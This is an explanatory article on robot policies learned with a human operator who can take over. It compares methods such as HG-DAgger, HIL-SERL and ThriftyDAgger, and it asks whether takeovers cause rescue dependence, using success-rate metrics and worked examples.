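# Do robots trained with an operator standing by come to depend on being rescued?

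## How robots learn while an operator stands ready to take over

Robots increasingly learn physical tasks, such as folding laundry or plugging in cables, instead of following movements an engineer programmed in advance. They learn a policy, a program that turns what the robot senses into its next actions. For a robot arm, the input is usually a few camera images and the positions of the joints, and the output is a short series of movements. Training often starts with demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the whole task. The policy then runs the robot while an operator watches, on site or remotely, and takes control when something goes wrong. Engineers call this period of human control a takeover or an intervention. The operator's actions during a takeover, called corrections, become training data for the next version of the policy.

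*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) tested the scheme in simulation and on a single test car. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a version of it on 16 two-armed robots that all contributed data to one shared policy, with tasks from restocking groceries to brewing tea. The scheme is appealing because the robots can do useful work while they learn. But the policy gathers its experience with an operator ready to help, and it may later have to work without one. Whether this makes it weaker when alone depends on how the training treats the takeovers.

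### Imitation, and how small errors grow

In imitation learning, the policy copies a person. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, trains on every recorded frame. Each frame pairs what the robot sensed at one time step with what the person did then. Training adjusts the policy until it produces similar actions from similar inputs, without using any measure of success at the task.

This works while the robot stays close to what the demonstrations covered. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show what can happen when it strays. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the human expert visits, and an attempt lasts T steps. If the robot met only those states, it would make about Tε mistakes per attempt. But a wrong action can carry the robot into a state the expert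 never visited, where ε no longer limits the error rate and, in the worst case, every later action is also wrong. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps and spoil up to T steps after it, so the bound on expected mistakes is T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, Tε is 0.1 mistakes per attempt and T²ε is 10.

Some tasks come closer to the worst case than others. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that many different steering actions will keep a car on the road. A robot pushing a coffee pod into a machine, however, has to follow one narrow sequence of movements, and a small deviation drives the pod into the rim.

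To remedy this, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects training data in the states the policy itself reaches. In each round, the current policy runs, and an expert labels every state it visited with the action the expert would have taken. These labels are added to the dataset, and a new policy learns from all of it. If the policy's error rate is ε on the states it reaches by itself, its extra cost compared with the expert is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If an expert could undo any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T rather than T².

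In early rounds, when the policy is still poor, DAgger lets the expert act in its place with a set probability at each step. But DAgger's performance guarantee requires this probability, averaged over the rounds, to shrink towards zero, because the training data have to come from states that the policy reaches on its own.

### One round of learning from takeovers

DAgger asks a lot of a human expert. By the count of Mandlekar and colleagues, a 30-second task with 20 control steps a second means 600 labels for every attempt. Kelly and colleagues add that people steer badly when their inputs have no effect, or when control flips back and forth at random, which feels to them like a lag in the controls. Their variant, human-gated DAgger or HG-DAgger, therefore lets the person decide when to take control and when to give it back. Their test task was a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles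 on a two-lane road. One round went like this:

1. A policy drives the car. The first one came from behavioral cloning on 10,000 frames of human driving.
2. The human driver watches. On judging that the car has entered an unsafe situation, the driver turns the steering wheel, which takes control away from the policy, and steers back to a safe and stable position.
3. The driver presses a button and the policy resumes.
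4. The system stores what the car sensed and what the driver did, but only for the time the driver had control. It discards the frames in which the policy was driving.
5. After about 2,000 new frames, a new policy learns from everything stored so far, and the next round begins.

After five such rounds, the policy drove without any human intervention. On eight simulated obstacle layouts, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioral cloning, as measured by collisions and road departures. The final round produced fewer than 2,000 frames because the policy seldom got into trouble by then.

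Later systems keep this loop and change the details. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm scoop rice from one bowl to another. The operator held a virtual-reality controller and pulled its trigger to take over when the arm was about to spill. The team's recordings also include the moments just before each takeover. Systems that keep frames recorded while the policy was acting must label every frame with who was in control. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that takeovers can otherwise hide the policy's failures, and calls for separate records of the motion the policy proposed and the action the robot executed.

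### Adding a critic

Robots can learn from failed attempts through reinforcement learning, which uses the outcome of each attempt, but not through imitation, which would teach them to repeat the failure. In reinforcement learning, the robot receives a reward, often 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. It is hard to tell from a single reward at the end of a long attempt which actions mattered, so many systems also train a critic, a function that estimates how much future reward follows from a state or an action.

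Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard rule for this. For each recorded step, the critic's estimate Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s moves towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward at that step, s′ is the next state, a′ is an action the current policy would choose there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. Repeated over many frames, the rule carries value backward from the moment of success to the steps that led up to it. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

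Such systems use corrections in different ways, and designers disagree about what each frame should be used to teach. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) presents Sirius, which has no critic and weights the frames by type. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents RECAP, which trains a large vision-language-action model, a policy that takes written instructions along with camera images. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the data for the policy and the critic separate.

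| System | What the policy learns from | What the critic learns from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues) | Demonstrations and corrections | No critic |
| Intervention Weighted Regression (Mandlekar and colleagues) | All frames, with corrections and other frames in equal numbers | No critic |
| Sirius (Liu and colleagues) | Corrections at half the total weight, plus demonstrations and the policy's own frames, except those just before a takeover | No critic |
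| HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues) | All frames, with corrections stored in two buffers and so drawn more often | The same frames |
| RECAP (Amin and colleagues) | All frames, each with a good or bad marker; corrections always count as good | All frames |
| HiL-IDQL (Ankile and colleagues) | The operator's frames from successful attempts | All frames, failures included |

Mandlekar and colleagues keep the policy's own frames in the training data because a policy that learns only from corrections can change its behavior abruptly between rounds and start making new mistakes. Liu and colleagues give zero weight to the 15 robot actions before each takeover so that the policy doesn't copy the actions that got the robot into trouble. Those 15 actions span about two seconds, which was their operator's typical reaction time.

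### Who is acting during training

During practice the robot's behavior comes from two sources. Write π for the policy, πₕ for the operator, and g(s) for the chance that the operator has control in state s. What drives the robot is then the mixture

π′(a|s) = g(s) πₕ(a|s) + (1 − g(s)) π(a|s)

Kelly and colleagues set g to 0 in states the driver considers safe and 1 elsewhere. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) let g take any value from 0 to 1 and depend on the last several steps, because that fits how people behave. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The people controlled the robot for roughly 40,000 of about 200,000 time steps. They tended to take over after a stretch in which the robot's prospects had stopped improving or had begun to fall. The quality of the robot's latest action hardly distinguished the moments when they stepped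 in.

So g is high in states where the policy is stuck and low in states where it does well. DAgger's coin toss instead gives the operator the same chance of control in every state, and that chance falls over the rounds. An operator's overall share of control may also fall as the policy improves, but g can stay close to 1 in the few states where the policy still fails.

If the operator takes over with probability 0.1 at each step in some stuck position, the policy keeps control for 50 steps in a row with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. With no operator, the takeover probability g is zero everywhere, and a policy that cannot free itself stays stuck for all 50 steps every time, in states that the mixture seldom visited. Takeovers can also make some states more common in training. Once an operator has seated the coffee pod, the policy can practice closing the lid from a position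 it might rarely have reached alone.

### Three reasons for failing alone

A policy that fails without an operator may simply not be good enough yet. Such a policy would have failed just as often if no operator had ever stood by, and it needs more or better ordinary training. Ankile and colleagues describe a policy that succeeded 86 percent of the time overall. Its training had covered all starting positions evenly, but some were harder, and a quarter of them accounted for 95 percent of the failures. Corrections do not fix every weakness either. Amin and colleagues note that a takeover disrupts the robot's run, that even expert operators correct unevenly, and that corrections do little for finer qualities such as speed.

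Another possibility is that the training data don't include the states the policy now encounters. If the operator always stepped in as the pod touched the rim, the dataset has no frames of a pod lying on its side, and the policy's actions in that state are close to guesswork. Flawless demonstrations leave the same gap even when no operator takes over, so the gap is evidence against takeovers only to the extent that they caused it.

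Alternatively, the training may have rewarded behavior that leads to rescue, a takeover that turns a failing attempt into a success. The critic passes value from later steps back to earlier ones, so it can credit the operator's success to the policy's actions that made the takeover necessary. Teegavarapu and colleagues used two critics to block a closely related effect.

Rescue dependence here means the part of a policy's poor performance without an operator that was caused by training with rescue available. It includes poor performance caused by gaps that takeovers left in the training data or by rewarding the policy for being rescued, but not poor performance that comes simply from a lack of skill.

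### The matched-training test

To find out which of these is at work, researchers need to train two matched policies with the same network, starting demonstrations, learning algorithm, robot time and help with resets (putting objects back between attempts). One policy practices with an operator who may take over, and the other practices without one. Both then run alone from the same starting positions. If the policy that practiced with an operator does worse, the difference is rescue dependence. If they fail equally often, there is no sign that the operator's presence did harm. Watching a single policy fail alone cannot settle the question, and neither can the success rate of robot and operator together, which was 100 percent for Liu and colleagues while their policies still had room to improve.

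Ankile and colleagues report a similar comparison on a simulated task called Square. When the starting positions varied little, a reinforcement learning algorithm called RLPD reached 84 percent success. HIL-SERL, which builds on RLPD and adds takeovers, reached 94 percent, so takeovers did no net harm there. With a broad range of starting positions, the two ended at 0 and 2 percent. The robot almost always failed with or without takeovers, which suggests a lack of skill rather than dependence on takeovers.

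The rice-scooping experiment supports the same conclusion for imitation learning. Ingelhag and colleagues compared policies trained on equal numbers of recordings, running each for ten trials of 45 seconds. The policy trained on 40 full demonstrations moved 19.8 grams of rice on average, while the one trained on 20 demonstrations plus 20 takeovers moved 35.4 grams. With 60 recordings, the averages were 41.0 and 49.2 grams, although the set with takeovers was little more than half as long in total. The advantage of including takeovers is clear at 40 recordings, but at 60 it is small compared with the spread between trials, which had standard deviations of 13.5 and 9.4 grams.

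These are net effects, so they can't rule out a real loss from failures that the policy never saw, because the benefit of corrections as training data can outweigh it. A finer test would keep the operator in both groups and vary one suspected cause at a time. The operator could wait longer before stepping in, to test the effect of missing states, or the designer could change whether a success after a takeover counts as the policy's own, to test the effect of the reward. Pure imitation learners are a useful check on the role of reward because they have none, so any rescue dependence they show must come from the data.

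## Assisted and autonomous success rates

The matched-training test compares policies that run alone. But most records from training with an operator standing by show what the robot and operator achieved together. Five measures help separate the policy's contribution from the operator's.

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assisted success rate | Share of attempts that succeed when an operator may take over | How often does the task get done with a person on hand? |
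| Autonomous success rate | Share of attempts that succeed when no one may take over | How often does it get done with nobody there? |
| Assistance gap | Assisted minus autonomous success rate, for the same policy and starting conditions | How much success does the operator add? |
| Takeover rate | Share of attempts with at least one takeover | How often does someone have to step in? |
| Human share of time steps | Share of time steps in which the operator has control | How much of the work does the person do? |

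The takeover rate counts a short nudge the same as a long rescue, whereas the human share depends on how long the operator is in control. Researchers compute the human share in two ways. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives a formula that averages the shares from individual attempts. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, divide the number of human-controlled steps in the last five attempts by the total number of steps in those attempts. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose nine attempts of 100 steps need no help, and a tenth lasts 900 steps, half of them under human control. The average of the shares is 5 percent, but the operator controlled 25 percent of all steps.

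A policy can still fail when the human share is zero. Yin and colleagues trained a robotic hand to pick up an object and place it in a target area. With one of their comparison methods, the human share over five attempts eventually fell to zero. When they disabled the takeover pedal and tested that method's policy, it succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts. One possible reason is that the operator had instructions to step in only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace. An attempt that ran out of time needed no takeover but counted as a failure in the test.

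### Neglect tolerance and ThriftyDAgger

Researchers in human-robot interaction faced a similar measurement problem long before these learning systems existed. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed to measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect tolerance. They assumed that a robot becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. If effectiveness is the robot's speed towards a goal, for example, neglect tolerance is the time until that speed drops below an acceptable minimum. They combined it with interaction effort, roughly the time a person needs to instruct the robot, into a measure called robot attention demand:

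RAD = IE / (IE + NT)

Here IE is interaction effort and NT is neglect tolerance. A robot that needs one minute of instruction for every nine minutes it works alone has an attention demand of 0.1. Attention demand is similar to the human share of time steps, but it also includes time the person spends thinking about what to tell the robot.

Olsen and Goodrich described two ways to measure neglect tolerance. An experimenter can put the robot in a random place with a random goal and time how long it keeps making progress. Or they can watch real use and time how long it is until the robot falters or the user gives a new instruction. Watching real use captures problems that people notice before the robot detects them, such as when it is heading quickly into a dead end. But the result then depends on the user as well as the robot, a weakness that takeover rates share. Someone who distrusts the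 robot steps in sooner, which makes the robot look less autonomous than it is.

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) tested trained policies once with no human available and once with a human who could take over, and reported both success rates. Their method is a variant of DAgger in which the robot asks for help when its situation is unlike its training data or when it estimates a low chance of success. In the earlier methods SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the robot asks for help when it expects its action to differ from the human's. A simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, and a physical surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs.

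| Training method | Ring, alone | Ring, assisted | Cable, alone | Cable, assisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioral cloning | 24/100 | not tested | 0/15 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | not tested | not tested |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | not tested | not tested |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 10/15 | 15/15 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 12/15 | 15/15 |

On the ring task, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger both reached 100 percent with help, but their success rates without it differed by 16 points. LazyDAgger had the smallest gap between assisted and autonomous success, 7 points, but its policy alone did worse than both. The gap is small because help rescued few of the failing attempts, presumably because the robot often didn't ask for help when it needed it.

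On the cable task, ThriftyDAgger's success rose from 12 of 15 attempts without human help to 15 of 15 with it, even though the human performed only about 2 percent of the actions in the successful assisted attempts.

### A worked example

Most training logs contain only assisted attempts. A hypothetical example shows how much can be learned about the policy from such logs. A policy that would succeed half the time when alone makes 1,000 attempts with an operator standing by. The operator takes over in 98 percent of the attempts that would have failed and, out of caution, in 20 percent of those that would have succeeded. After either kind of takeover, the operator completes the task 98 percent of the time.

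| | Operator takes over | Operator leaves it alone | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would have succeeded alone | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Would have failed alone | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Total | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

The operator takes over 590 attempts, a takeover rate of 59 percent, and completes 578 of them. The policy completes another 400 by itself, so the assisted success rate is about 98 percent and the assistance gap is about 48 points.

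The attempts that the operator left alone are a biased sample for estimating the autonomous rate, because the operator removed nearly all the failures by taking over. The policy succeeded in 400 of those 410 attempts, which is also about 98 percent, but this figure mostly measures how well the operator spots trouble. If the policy succeeded alone only 10 percent of the time, the same operator would still produce an 82 percent success rate in untouched attempts and a 96 percent assisted rate.

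Counting every takeover as a failure gives an autonomous success rate of 40 percent, which is too low because the operator interrupted 100 of the attempts needlessly.

No better formula can fix this, because the log doesn't contain the rows of the table. It shows 400 untouched successes, 10 untouched failures and 590 takeovers. If every attempt with a takeover would have failed, the autonomous rate is 40 percent. If every one would have succeeded, it is 99 percent. In general, write S for the share of all attempts that succeed untouched, H for the takeover rate and q for the fraction of taken-over attempts that the policy would have completed. The autonomous success rate is then

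p = S + qH

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, p can be anywhere from S to S + H. The width of that range is the takeover rate, so the range is narrow only when takeovers are rare. In the example q is 100/590, or 17 percent, but nobody could know that from the log.

### Estimating how a taken-over attempt would have ended

In simulation, researchers can measure q directly by returning to the moment before a takeover and letting the policy continue. Sun, Li and Tian (2026) did this in *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, with an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, as the operator. They added a detector to a finished policy that predicts when the policy needs help and calls Astra, which can move the arm or hand control straight back.

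Astra moved the arm in 13 of 200 attempts. The other 187 all succeeded, so based on the log alone, the autonomous rate is between 93.5 and 100 percent. In 65 reruns without help, started from the states just before the 13 takeovers, the policy succeeded 33 times, or 51 percent. Using that figure for q gives an autonomous rate of 96.8 percent. In a separate test of 200 attempts without Astra, the policy succeeded 95.5 percent of the time, which is close to the estimate and well below the 100 percent rate for attempts in which Astra didn't move the arm.

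The reruns also show that some of the help was unnecessary. In at least four of the 13 cases, the policy succeeded in all five reruns. In one of those four, Astra took over and then failed the task.

A physical robot can't be returned exactly to an earlier moment, but for some tasks a simulation can estimate what would have happened without the operator's help. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) examined 6.1 million miles of automated driving with a trained operator behind the wheel. For each takeover, they simulated what the car's software would have done over the next few seconds. More than 99.9 percent of the simulations ended without contact with another road user, since most takeovers had nothing to do with safety. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts. Another 18 contacts actually happened, a count that also covers 65,000 miles with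 nobody at the wheel. Treating every takeover as a crash would have exaggerated the danger hundreds of times over, while ignoring takeovers would have missed more than half of the contacts. Schwall and colleagues call these simulations informative but not definitive, partly because the simulations have to model how other drivers would have reacted.

Without a simulator, researchers can compare interventions with similar situations in which no one stepped in. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) does this for robots that explore an area. After an intervention, the robots explored 7.7 square meters more than in closely matched cases where they continued alone, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6.5 to 9.0. The reliability of this comparison depends on the matching. If operators reacted to something the data don't record, the matched cases were different from the start.

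Running every scene both with and without help avoids that problem but requires twice as many attempts. *Body and Soul* (2026) compares 200 such pairs, where the help came from an AI that could reword the robot's instructions or take control. The robot succeeded 141 times with help and 115 times without it, a gap of 13 percentage points. This is a net figure, since the robot succeeded only with help in 37 pairs and only without it in 11. In ten of the 37, the policy produced every action under the original instructions, so chance also played a part. The paper finds evidence that an intervention helped in 23 of the 37.

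### Near-perfect together, much weaker alone

The figures in the worked example are close to those of a real campaign. Ankile and colleagues trained a robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen into a holder with about a millimeter of clearance, placing a square nut on a peg, and pressing a rope into two clips. Over five rounds of data collection, the operator and robot together completed 98 percent of 1,009 attempts, with no round below 90 percent. Most failures were mistakes the operator could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

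The policies did much worse when they started from positions they had not trained on and ran without takeovers. The table gives their success rates after three of the rounds and the takeover rate across all collection attempts that the team kept for training.

| Task | Alone after round 1 | Alone after round 2 | Alone after round 5 | Takeover rate in collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pen into holder | 38% | 47% | 64% | 71% |
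| Nut onto peg | 34% | 54% | 70% | 72% |
| Rope into clips | 6% | 10% | 28% | 97% |

When a critic chose among the actions that the final policies proposed, their success rates rose to 76, 72 and 34 percent, with the rope task the lowest. The operator had stepped in on nearly every rope attempt, but controlled the robot for only 36 to 44 percent of the time steps in each round.

If takeovers counted as failures, the autonomous success rates during collection would be 29, 28 and 3 percent. The rates measured in tests, averaged over all rounds, were 46, 51 and 17 percent. Part of the difference comes from early takeovers. Ankile and colleagues note that operators step in before a mistake becomes irreversible, so they interrupt some attempts that would have succeeded. The team also deliberately started collection attempts from positions where earlier policies had failed, while the tests covered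 the whole range of starting positions evenly.

Because of this mismatch, subtracting the test results from 98 percent gives only a rough assistance gap. A parallel campaign offers a fairer comparison because it drew its starting positions at random from the whole range. On the rope task, its operator and robot together completed 500 of 508 attempts, while none of its policies completed more than 9 of 50 alone. This comparison is still inexact because the policies that collected most of the rope data used a different type of arm command from those in the test, but such differences can't explain a gap of about 80 points.

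### Why a large gap is not evidence of dependence

An 80-point gap does not by itself show that the robot had learned to rely on its operator. Before the first round of the rope task, the policies in both campaigns had learned only from full demonstrations, so they could not have come to depend on takeovers. In tests, these policies succeeded alone in 3 of 50 attempts in one campaign and 1 of 50 in the other. In the first round of collection, each campaign's operator and robot together completed 100 of 101 attempts. The gap was already more than 90 points, and it shrank in later rounds as the policies trained on takeovers.

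The arithmetic explains why. Write c for the fraction of coming failures that the operator catches, k for the fraction of takeovers that the operator completes and f for the fraction of would-be successes that the operator interrupts. The assistance gap is

(1 − p)ck − pf(1 − k)

The first term is the rescues and the second is the successes that the operator spoils. With a skilled operator, c and k are close to 1, so the gap is close to 1 − p, the policy's failure rate when alone. A large gap therefore means that the policy often fails and the operator is good at correcting its failures, but we can't tell from the gap why the policy fails.

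Training with rescue available can narrow the gap between assisted and autonomous success. In the ring experiment, Hoque and colleagues gave behavioral cloning extra human demonstrations, containing about as many human actions as the other methods received as help. That policy had never been rescued, and it succeeded alone in 24 percent of attempts, compared with 73 percent for ThriftyDAgger. If the same operator had brought both to 100 percent, the gap would have been 76 points for behavioral cloning and 27 for ThriftyDAgger.

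For the same assistance gap, the matched-training test can show that training with rescue available helped or hurt a policy. The policy in the worked example has a gap of 48 points and succeeds alone 50 percent of the time. If the matched policy, which practiced without an operator, succeeds 70 percent of the time, training with rescue available lowered the autonomous success rate by 20 points. If the matched policy succeeds 30 percent of the time, that training raised the rate by 20 points.

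A small gap between assisted and autonomous success rates does not prove that a policy is independent of rescue either. A policy that succeeds alone in 90 percent of attempts can have a gap of at most 10 points. But if a matched policy trained without rescue succeeds alone in 97 percent, then training with rescue available caused most of the first policy's failures.

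## How early takeovers keep failure and recovery out of the training data

Rescue can weaken a policy even when nothing in its training rewards being rescued. An operator who steps in early prevents failures, but this also keeps them out of the training data. If the policy later works alone, it may reach states for which it has no training data.

Suppose a policy controls the robot for the first 120 steps of an attempt and the operator controls it for the remaining 180. Nobody finds out what would have happened if the policy had continued from step 121. Some systems also log the actions that the policy proposes during the takeover. For example, *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), a system for correcting robots with one or two arms, stores both the proposed action and the executed one at every step. But the policy makes those proposals in states that the operator brought about, so they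 don't show where its own actions would have led.

Most obviously, early takeovers keep deep failures, such as a cable wound around the gripper, out of the log. They also keep out the policy's own recoveries, because a policy that was about to steady itself can look just like one that was about to fail. Finally, when the operator completes the task, the attempt ends in success, so the log has no failure to attach to the policy's earlier actions.

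Sometimes the operator's prediction is used in place of the missing outcome. The detector in *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) halts the robot when it predicts a failure, and the operator then says whether the policy will fail. If the operator says no, the detector becomes more permissive and the policy continues. If the operator says yes, the operator takes over, and nobody learns whether the policy would have failed.

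The operator may also keep control for too long. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that operators who decide manually when to return control can continue past the recovery into states the policy already handles.

### A count over 100 attempts

In a hypothetical example of why the timing of a takeover matters, a robot arm carries a peg to a hole. In 100 attempts without help, the policy keeps the peg within 1 cm of the right path 40 times. In another 20, the peg drifts 2 to 3 cm off, but the policy brings it back and finishes the task. In the remaining 40, the error grows past 4 cm and the attempt fails.

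One operator takes over as soon as the error reaches 1 cm and completes every attempt. Another waits until it reaches 4 cm, completes 36 of the 40 attempts that get that far, and drops the peg in the other four.

| What the data contain | Takeover at 1 cm | Takeover at 4 cm | No takeovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts with a takeover | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Largest error under the policy's control | 1 cm | 4 cm | More than 4 cm |
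| The policy's own recoveries from 2–3 cm | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Operator's corrections | 60, starting at 1 cm | 40, starting at 4 cm | 0 |
| Policy failures that run to their end | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Attempts that end in success | 100 | 96 | 60 |

The early operator's log doesn't distinguish the 20 attempts that would have recovered from the 40 that would have failed, so the autonomous success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. The patient operator's log narrows the range to 60 to 100 percent, and the true rate is 60. Any rule that treats the actions before a takeover as mistakes will also be wrong more often with the early operator, because a third of those takeovers interrupt a policy that would have recovered.

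Even the patient operator's data contain no attempts in which the policy was left to fail without a takeover. Ankile and colleagues collect such failures by letting the policy make 50 attempts without takeovers in each round's tests. The critic then learns from the failures.

Having fewer failures in the data does not have to mean failing more often. Write d for the share of attempts that get into deep trouble and r for the chance that the policy recovers from it. The failure rate is then

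d(1 − r)

Early corrections lower d, the share of attempts that drift far, because they teach the policy to turn back at 1 cm. Late corrections raise r, the share of those attempts in which the policy recovers. Suppose the policy trained on the early operator's data drifts further than 1 cm in 6 of 100 attempts and fails in all 6 because it has never seen such states. Its failure rate is 6 percent. Suppose the policy trained on the late operator's data reaches 4 cm in 40 of 100 attempts but recovers in 80 percent of them. Its failure rate is 8 percent, so in this example the early operator's data produces the better policy.

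Now suppose that, where the robot will work, something bumps the arm far off course in 10 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The first policy fails in all 10, which raises its failure rate to 16 percent. The second recovers in 8 and fails 10 percent of the time overall. The states missing from the training data matter most when something other than the policy's own small errors can put the robot in them.

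### When people actually step in

Real operators don't follow a fixed threshold. The eight people whom Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled, rather than after a single bad action. Each of them supervised one HIL-SERL training run on each of three tasks, and the 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps. To judge the timing of the takeovers, the team first trained a reference policy for each task, along with a value function V* that estimates how close a state is to success. They measured progress over the last k steps as

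V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ)

By this measure, progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant.

Some operators wait until the robot has stalled before taking over. The training data then include the stall, but not how it would have ended without help.

The timing of the takeovers may partly reflect the study's own protocol, since participants intervened when they judged the robot's behavior to be unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. Nothing could break in the simulation, so participants risked little by waiting. Stalled progress also explains only part of the timing. When the team used it to predict takeovers in data they had set aside, 17.5 percent of the predictions were right, compared with 8.4 percent for random guesses at the same overall rate. The predictions covered 61 percent of the real takeovers.

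The corrections varied in quality. By the reference estimates, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control. Some of this may reflect a difference in method, since a person might grasp an object from the left where the reference policy grasps it from the right. But takeovers do not reliably replace bad behavior with good, so Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints for exploration rather than models to copy exactly.

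People also step in too late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had human experts supervise a car in a driving simulator. Sometimes the experts didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw the car slowly making a mistake and may have waited to see whether it would correct itself. In some cases they took control too late to prevent a crash.

Other takeovers are unnecessary because the policy would have succeeded anyway, as Ankile and colleagues noted about their own data collection. The paired runs in *Body and Soul* give a rough idea of how often this happens when the helper is an AI model. The helper took control in about 65 of the 200 scenes, and the policy had solved 14 of those (22 percent) when it ran alone. Nine of those 14 scenes ended in failure when the helper took over. Chance differences between two runs of the same scene account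 for some of these cases, and the helper generally took over after the robot had already stalled or made a wrong move.

Operators left to their own judgment sometimes take over early, sometimes late and sometimes needlessly. *RaC* (2025), which sets rules for deliberately recording recovery, finds that without such rules it is hard to strike a good balance between recovering from an error and carrying on with the task.

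### What it means when the operator does nothing

The stretches in which an operator watches without stepping in also carry information. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE* (2025), model how people decide. The operator can't see the robot's next action in advance, so they compare what they would do themselves with what they expect the robot to do. If the operator's preferred action in state s is a, the probability of a takeover is

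Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Here a′ is the action the operator expects from the robot, E averages over the actions the operator thinks possible, and Q measures how good an action is. The constant c is the effort of taking over, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. When a robot arm moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, a person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a bad action would do more damage.

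With c = 1, an operator who expects the robot's action to be as good as their own takes control 16 percent of the time. If they expect their own action to be 3 units better, they take control 98 percent of the time. If taking control is more trouble, with c = 3, the same 3-unit difference leads to a takeover only half the time. When the operator does nothing, this is therefore evidence that the robot's expected action was good enough, but it is weak evidence if taking control is hard.

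Korkmaz and Bıyık train the policy to account for both the operator's actions and the moments when the operator leaves the robot alone. They started with a policy that could not get a physical robot arm to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. After four rounds of three attempts each, it succeeded 80 percent of the time. In a separate study with ten participants, their model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network.

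This method recovers information that pure imitation of corrections discards, but it can count an operator's waiting as approval. In the peg example, the operator who waits until 4 cm does nothing while the peg is 3 cm off course. The model would infer from this that the policy's actions there were acceptable. That is true of the 20 attempts in which the policy recovered, but in the other 40 the operator was only waiting. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state and doesn't account for people who wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way. The method also provides no information about errors larger than 1 cm if the operator never lets the policy make them.

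### The case for stepping in early

Waiting to take over is risky. Ablett and colleagues object to the original form of DAgger because it lets an unfinished policy run into many failures, which they call potentially catastrophic for real robots. Earlier methods avoid this by having an operator watch constantly and step in when they judge that the robot has reached a "point of no return". If the operator waits longer, correction may be impossible, for example because the robot has already knocked an object off the table.

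Late corrections also leave out how to avoid the mistake. If the policy drops an object on the way to its target, Ankile and colleagues note, the correction shows how to pick it up again but not how to carry it without dropping it, which is the more important lesson. They had the operator finish the correction, put the objects back in the same starting position and demonstrate the whole task. On the pen task, the policy succeeded in 38 percent of attempts after one round with these extra demonstrations and in 14 percent without them, although both versions used the same number of recorded attempts. After the second round the two were almost level, at 47 and 48 percent.

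Corrections that begin before a failure can produce strong policies. Ai and colleagues had operators take over as the policy approached a failure, on eight tasks that ranged from hanging up a mug to preparing breakfast bowls. They trained only on demonstrations and frames in which the operator had control. Over four rounds of 25 attempts, the average autonomous success rate rose from 25.6 to 93.9 percent. Adding 100 full demonstrations instead raised it to 58.3 percent. On the peg task, the starting policy succeeded in 7 of 25 attempts, the policy trained with more demonstrations in 12, and the policy trained with corrections in 23.

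These policies worked well alone without ever training on their own failures, so a policy trained on a log without failures won't necessarily depend on being rescued. But the experiment didn't include an operator who waited longer to take over, so it can't show whether later takeovers would have worked better or worse.

Recording more failures helps only if the learning method can treat them as failures. Ai and colleagues tested an imitation learner that copies everything in the log, including the frames recorded while the policy was in control. In a simulated task of moving strawberries, its success rate after four rounds was 10.8 percent, compared with 92.8 percent when the policy learned only from demonstrations and corrections. In a second simulated task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the success rates were 88.0 and 90.0 percent.

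### Studies that vary the timing

Few experiments vary when the takeover happens and then test the policy on its own. Two recent ones do, both in simulation and with a computer program as the expert.

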